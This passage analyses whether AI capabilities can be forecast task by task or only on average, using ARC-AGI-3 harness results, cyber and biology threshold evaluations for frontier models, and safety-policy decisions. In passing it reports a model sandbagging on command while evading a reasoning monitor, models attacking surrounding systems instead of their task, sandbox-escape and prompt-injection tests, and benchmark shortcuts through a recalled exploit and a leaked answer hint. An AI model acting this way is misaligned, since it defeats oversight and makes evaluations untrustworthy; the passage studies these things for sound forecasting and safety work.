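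ARC Prize's observations suggest a reason for the steep curve. Its benchmark scores players on whether they finish a game and on how few actions they need. ARC Prize found that leading models usually act about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules, so a game's score can rise sharply as soon as a model understands it. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even on games they could solve.

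The score also depends on the software around the model, known as the *harness*. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

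| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model scores anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness and the effort level, so a prediction of its score would have had to specify both. The difference between 0.5% in March and 99.9% in September reflects both a better model and more helpful software.

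Scores on tests in the same field can also depart from their trends together. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that performance on its cyber tasks had risen above the trend it had estimated. Cyber tasks require related skills, so their forecast errors, like those on the mathematics and coding tests, are less likely to cancel out in an average.

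### Choosing the surprise afterwards

With so many benchmarks available, it is easy to find one where the forecast was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a well-calibrated 95% range for each of the 41 benchmarks in the Epoch index, and the errors are independent. About two results should fall outside their ranges, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. Reporting only the largest miss will make single-task forecasts look much worse than they are.

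Benchmark design adds to the problem. *General capability* argues that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. ARC Prize openly designs new tests as models master the old ones. When every model fails a test, scores can only stay flat or rise, and rising scores attract more attention.

Different tests can support opposite conclusions about whether agents improve as they work. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience. Epoch AI described it as a game that AI can't master and said the results suggest that models struggle to learn from experience. That same month, ByteDance's team published average scores that rose throughout 12 hours of work. Both findings can be true, because an agent's average score can rise across many tasks even if it fails at one game.

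A better test of predictability fixes its list of benchmarks before the new model's results are known, and includes the forecasts that succeed as well as those that fail. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and experienced forecasters. Its forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, was wrong. Because the forecast was made before the result was known, this error is better evidence than a surprising benchmark found afterwards. How much this error shows about single-task forecasts in general depends on how the institute's other forecasts from the same round turned out.

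## Which capability claims need a forecast of their own

A claim about a single ability of a future model needs its own forecast, because it can turn out true or false while the average score stays exactly on trend. A forecast of the average can support claims about many tasks at once. A missed forecast for one benchmark does little harm if nobody was relying on that benchmark.

### Claims that an average can support

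Errors that cancel in an average don't matter to someone who only wants to know how fast models are improving overall. A change in the trend, such as the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024, is a bigger danger to their forecast.

A forecast of the average is also enough for a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger run of the same recipe. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate to within 3%. A developer who expects that rate to fall by 8 points can weigh the gain against the cost without knowing which tasks will improve. Forecasting the average for a new recipe requires training new small models, because a change of recipe can shift scores on many tasks in the same direction.

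A forecaster can even use an average to estimate roughly how many tasks in a known set a model will soon solve, if they also know how widely the scores vary. Suppose the forecast average over 50 tasks is 60%, the scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a task counts as solved above 80%. That threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the average, so about 9% of the tasks, or four or five, should exceed it. The expected number is one if the standard deviation is 10 points and eight if it is 20.

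Safety policies also contain claims about overall pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. An average over many tasks could show that progress had sped up, but not why. METR (2026) studied the same question from outside the company using five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR did not intend this work to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so even a claim about pace needs an argument connecting it to the test scores.

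### A single named ability

The 50-task forecast is much less useful to someone who cares about one task. It doesn't distinguish that task from the other 49, so the task has a 9% chance of scoring above 80%. But if the scatter is independent across tasks, the chance that at least one of the 50 scores above 80% is about 99%. It can be almost certain that some ability on a list will cross a threshold even when each one is unlikely to.

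Evidence about the task itself can greatly change the 9% estimate, even if the forecast average stays at 60%. Suppose results from small models predict a score of 85% on this task, and the errors of such forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of exceeding 80% is then 84%. If the results predict 70% instead, the chance is about 2%.

Claims that an ability will stay absent are even harder to support. When every small model fails a task, their scores don't show whether the next model will fail too, and even a large model's failures can be weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security company Irregular in which neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any of seven "Elite" hacking challenges. A model that could solve a third of all such challenges would still fail seven in a row about 6% of the time.

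A model can also score low for reasons other than a lack of ability. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more ability. A model may also underperform on purpose. When testers told Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperforms without being told to.

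A forecast of the average can be accurate even when one task shows inverse scaling, meaning its score falls as models scale up. If 49 tasks rise by 5 points and one falls by 20, the average rises by 4.5. A forecaster who expected the declining task to follow the average would miss its score by 24.5 points.

Similarly, the training data that gives the best average score may be a poor choice for a particular task. Ranking datasets by training small models on them is also much more reliable for some tasks than for others.

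### Chains, reliability and rare behaviour

Many of the abilities that matter most for safety involve several steps. An attacker may have to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and then use the access gained to reach another machine. If the steps are independent and have success rates p₁ to pₙ, the chance of completing all of them is the product of those rates, and

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ [(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n]^n

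If the steps in a ten-step chain have an average success rate of 90%, the upper limit on the whole chain's success rate is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chain reaches that limit only when every step has the same success rate.

| Success rates of the ten steps | Average | Chance of completing the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Five at 100%, five at 80% | 90% | 33% |
| Nine at 95%, one at 45% | 90% | 28% |
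| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% |

The 35% limit assumes that the steps fail independently. If all ten steps fail together in the same tenth of attempts, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt fails at exactly one step, with all ten equally likely, the chain never succeeds. Without knowing how failures coincide, a forecaster can conclude only that the chain succeeds between 0% and 90% of the time.

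Agents can also retry failed steps. If an agent notices each failure and gets three independent attempts at every step, a 90% success rate per attempt becomes 99.9% per step, and the ten-step chain succeeds 99% of the time. Retries don't help with a step that always fails, so a forecaster needs to know about both the weakest step and the agent's chances to recover from errors.

Claims of high reliability need their own forecast because they depend on small differences near the top of the scale. METR's 80% horizons, for example, can rank two models differently from its 50% horizons. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In OpenAI's tests, the share of these attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That gain would add only 0.07 points to an average over 50 tests, but the failure rate fell 18-fold. If an attacker makes 100 independent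 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 98% to 19%. A forecast within 1 point would be excellent for most averages, but an error of that size is nearly five times Astra's failure rate of 0.21%.

Rare behaviour may not appear in tests. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test with 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million runs after release would produce about 100 cases. As a rule of thumb, when n independent runs show no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no cases, and those runs must be representative of real use.

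Near misses can help a forecaster look further ahead. Hydrologists estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from the largest floods in shorter records. Similarly, a forecaster could use the probabilities that a model gives to a dangerous answer's tokens to measure how likely each prompt is to trigger that answer. Suppose the probability is 1 in 100,000 for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the worst of 10,000. If the pattern continues, it will be about 1 in 10 for the worst of a million.

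That calculation extrapolates to more uses of the same model. Extrapolating to another model is riskier, because training can change a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Sol's rate was a poor guide to Astra's, and Astra's true rate may still be above zero.

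Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. But it lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do) might change suddenly with scale.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided

Both companies' safety policies set thresholds for specific abilities, and in September 2026 both companies judged new models against them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two definitions, neither of which sets a benchmark score. The first requires the model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help. The second requires it to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only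 a high-level goal.

To decide whether Astra met the threshold, OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments. These are some of the results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software of the kind used to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
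| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out long attacks (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI also used two larger sets of known flaws, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym. A third benchmark was ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this may overstate its ability. On one problem, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different historical flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

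The expert assessments came closest to the definition of Critical. Astra had to attack a browser and an operating-system kernel while OpenAI's specialists supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two teams used different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but deciding that Astra had crossed the threshold still took judgment.

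*Path to Astra* mentions no forecast based on smaller or earlier models. In August, OpenAI had warned that it could not rule out the Critical level, but that warning came from preliminary tests of Astra itself. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and the company paused any work with Astra that did not yet comply. A reliable forecast could have allowed OpenAI to prepare those safeguards earlier.

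Past scores would have provided little basis for such a forecast. OpenAI had retired the two tests it used for the lower level, High, because models had nearly mastered them, and several of the replacements were new. GPT-5.6 Sol's single success on Sandbox Bench would also have been little help in predicting how many targets the next model would break. Running earlier models many times on each target might have revealed low success rates that were already rising.

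OpenAI's High level for biology covers helping novices make known threats, and the company sets indicative pass marks for it. The last column of the table counts refusals as successes, as OpenAI does to avoid underestimating a model that could answer but refuses.

| Biology test | Pass mark | Score | Score counting refusals as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
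| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it passes three of the four tests when refusals count as successes. Its average score across the four tests is 65% counted that way and 52% otherwise, both above the average pass mark of 50%. But the average doesn't show that Astra falls below the pass mark on published protocols under both counts, or that its result on tacit knowledge depends entirely on how refusals are counted.

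OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers models that can help experts create new threats, or can complete the whole process without human intervention. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests for this level, three of which were new. In one test, a model predicts how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2. The score is the share of variation that the predictions explain, and the pass mark is 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, so a straight line would reach the pass mark after two more improvements of 0.10. But another version of Astra, trained without the usual refusals, scored 0.35. With that score, the line would reach the pass mark after five more improvements of 0.05. The choice of version changes the forecast this much because the line is fitted to only two generations of models.

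Anthropic defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In its summary of the decision, Anthropic names no individual tests and mentions no forecast. It says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

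In an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR says that Anthropic used both automated tests and tests run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of asks a model to design RNA sequences. Anthropic introduced it in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8.

High scores elsewhere can't make up for a disqualifying weakness, just as the other nine steps can't make up for the one that always fails in the ten-step chain. To forecast when a model will reach CB-2, Anthropic would have to predict when such weaknesses will disappear, and they could disappear with little change in the average score.

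### The case for a few general abilities

One objection is that separate forecasts are mostly unnecessary because a few general abilities account for most differences between models. Ruan and colleagues' published formulas predicted several single-task scores for newer models from a handful of simple benchmarks. A model can also gain a dangerous skill through general progress, without training aimed at it. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes any cyber skill mainly to general improvements.

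On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Opus 5 scored 162.1, about the same as the 161 for Fable 5, a sister model of Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, judges Opus 5 to be much closer to Mythos 5 than to the older Opus 4.8 on dangerous tasks, which fits the index scores. But he also says Opus 5 can't link many exploits together the way Mythos 5 can. For a decision about cyber safeguards, that difference may matter more than the similarity.

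Hardy and colleagues tested how much a single general ability leaves out by fitting several statistical models to answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard and predicting held-out answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the version with only a general ability rated the right one as more likely to be right 90% of the time. Adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%, halving the errors. A version with separate abilities for each benchmark and no general ability also reached 95%. All of these versions predicted missing answers from existing language models, so the results do not show how well either approach would forecast a larger one.

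Astra's gains were also uneven. Its scores on the four cyber tests above were on average 32 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On five biology tests for which OpenAI gives percentages for both models, the change ranged from −7.6 to +14 points and averaged close to zero. The average gain across all nine tests was 14 points. If a forecaster had known this average in advance and applied it to every test, the forecasts would have been 9 to 27 points too low on the cyber tests and too high on four of the five biology tests.

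This comparison uses tests chosen after the results were known, and the biology test with the largest fall was flawed because the name of a setting revealed how many answers were correct. Some earlier versions of Astra had detected this. Assuming a second general ability, for cyber skill, would also explain much of the difference. But a forecaster would then have to predict how much the next training run will improve each ability, which is harder than predicting overall progress.

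The general-ability approach can settle a claim without a separate forecast if it predicts the right thing in cases it has not seen. What it has to predict depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the approach would have to predict |
| --- | --- |
| A named ability will cross a threshold | Which held-out tasks cross it, better than by giving each task the same chance |
| An ability will stay absent | Which tasks stay unsolved at a larger scale while others improve |
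| A score will fall | Which tasks decline, before anyone tests the larger model |
| A chain of steps will succeed | Success on whole chains, including ones with a weak step |
| A model will be highly reliable | Failure rates below 1%, with a small error relative to those rates |
| A behaviour will be rare | How often it occurs in far more runs than the forecast used |
| Some training data suits one task | The order of the data for that task, more accurately than the order by average score |

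The 50-task example gives a baseline for the threshold claim. A forecaster who knows only the average gives every task a 9% chance of crossing 80%. The mean squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes (1 for crossing, 0 for not) would be about 0.083. If forecasts based on a few general abilities bring this error well below 0.083 on new tasks and larger models, a separate forecast adds less. Ruan and colleagues report encouraging results, but they predicted average accuracy on each task, which is not enough for the claims about chains, reliability or rare behaviour.

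### What a per-task forecast should report

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model will score above 75% on a test of 400 software flaws. A useful forecast might read: "We expect 62%, with an 80% interval from 52% to 72%. The model gets one attempt at each flaw, and refusals count as failures. We fitted the curve to six models, the largest of which scored 48%. The new model will use 20 times as much compute as that one. Our last eight forecasts over a similar increase in compute missed by 6 points on average, and six of the eight results fell inside their 80% intervals."

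The baseline is 48%, the score if nothing changes. Here the expected gain is 14 points and a typical error is 6 points, so the forecast adds information beyond the baseline.

The interval lets readers work out the chance of crossing the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval of plus or minus 10 points means a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the chance of exceeding 75% is about 5%. When a decision depends on a yes-or-no outcome, the forecast should state the probability of that outcome.

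The forecast should give the small models' scores as well as the range of scale, so readers can see how many were above chance. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check every scaling law in their own setting, using plots and standard tests of the fit.

The scoring rule has to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much working time the model gets, and how refusals count. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, which is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but its average success rate was 59%, which is more relevant to a user who needs the model to work each time. The test also has to stay the same. Between the reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench and improved the grading of SEC-bench Pro, so anyone fitting a trend would have to rescore the earlier model first.

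A record of past accuracy should include every forecast the developer made with the method, including those that failed. The record must also be long to show that the intervals are right. If a developer's 80% intervals really captured only 60% of results, six or more out of eight results would still fall inside them about a third of the time. With 40 forecasts, 30 or more results would fall inside them less than 5% of the time.
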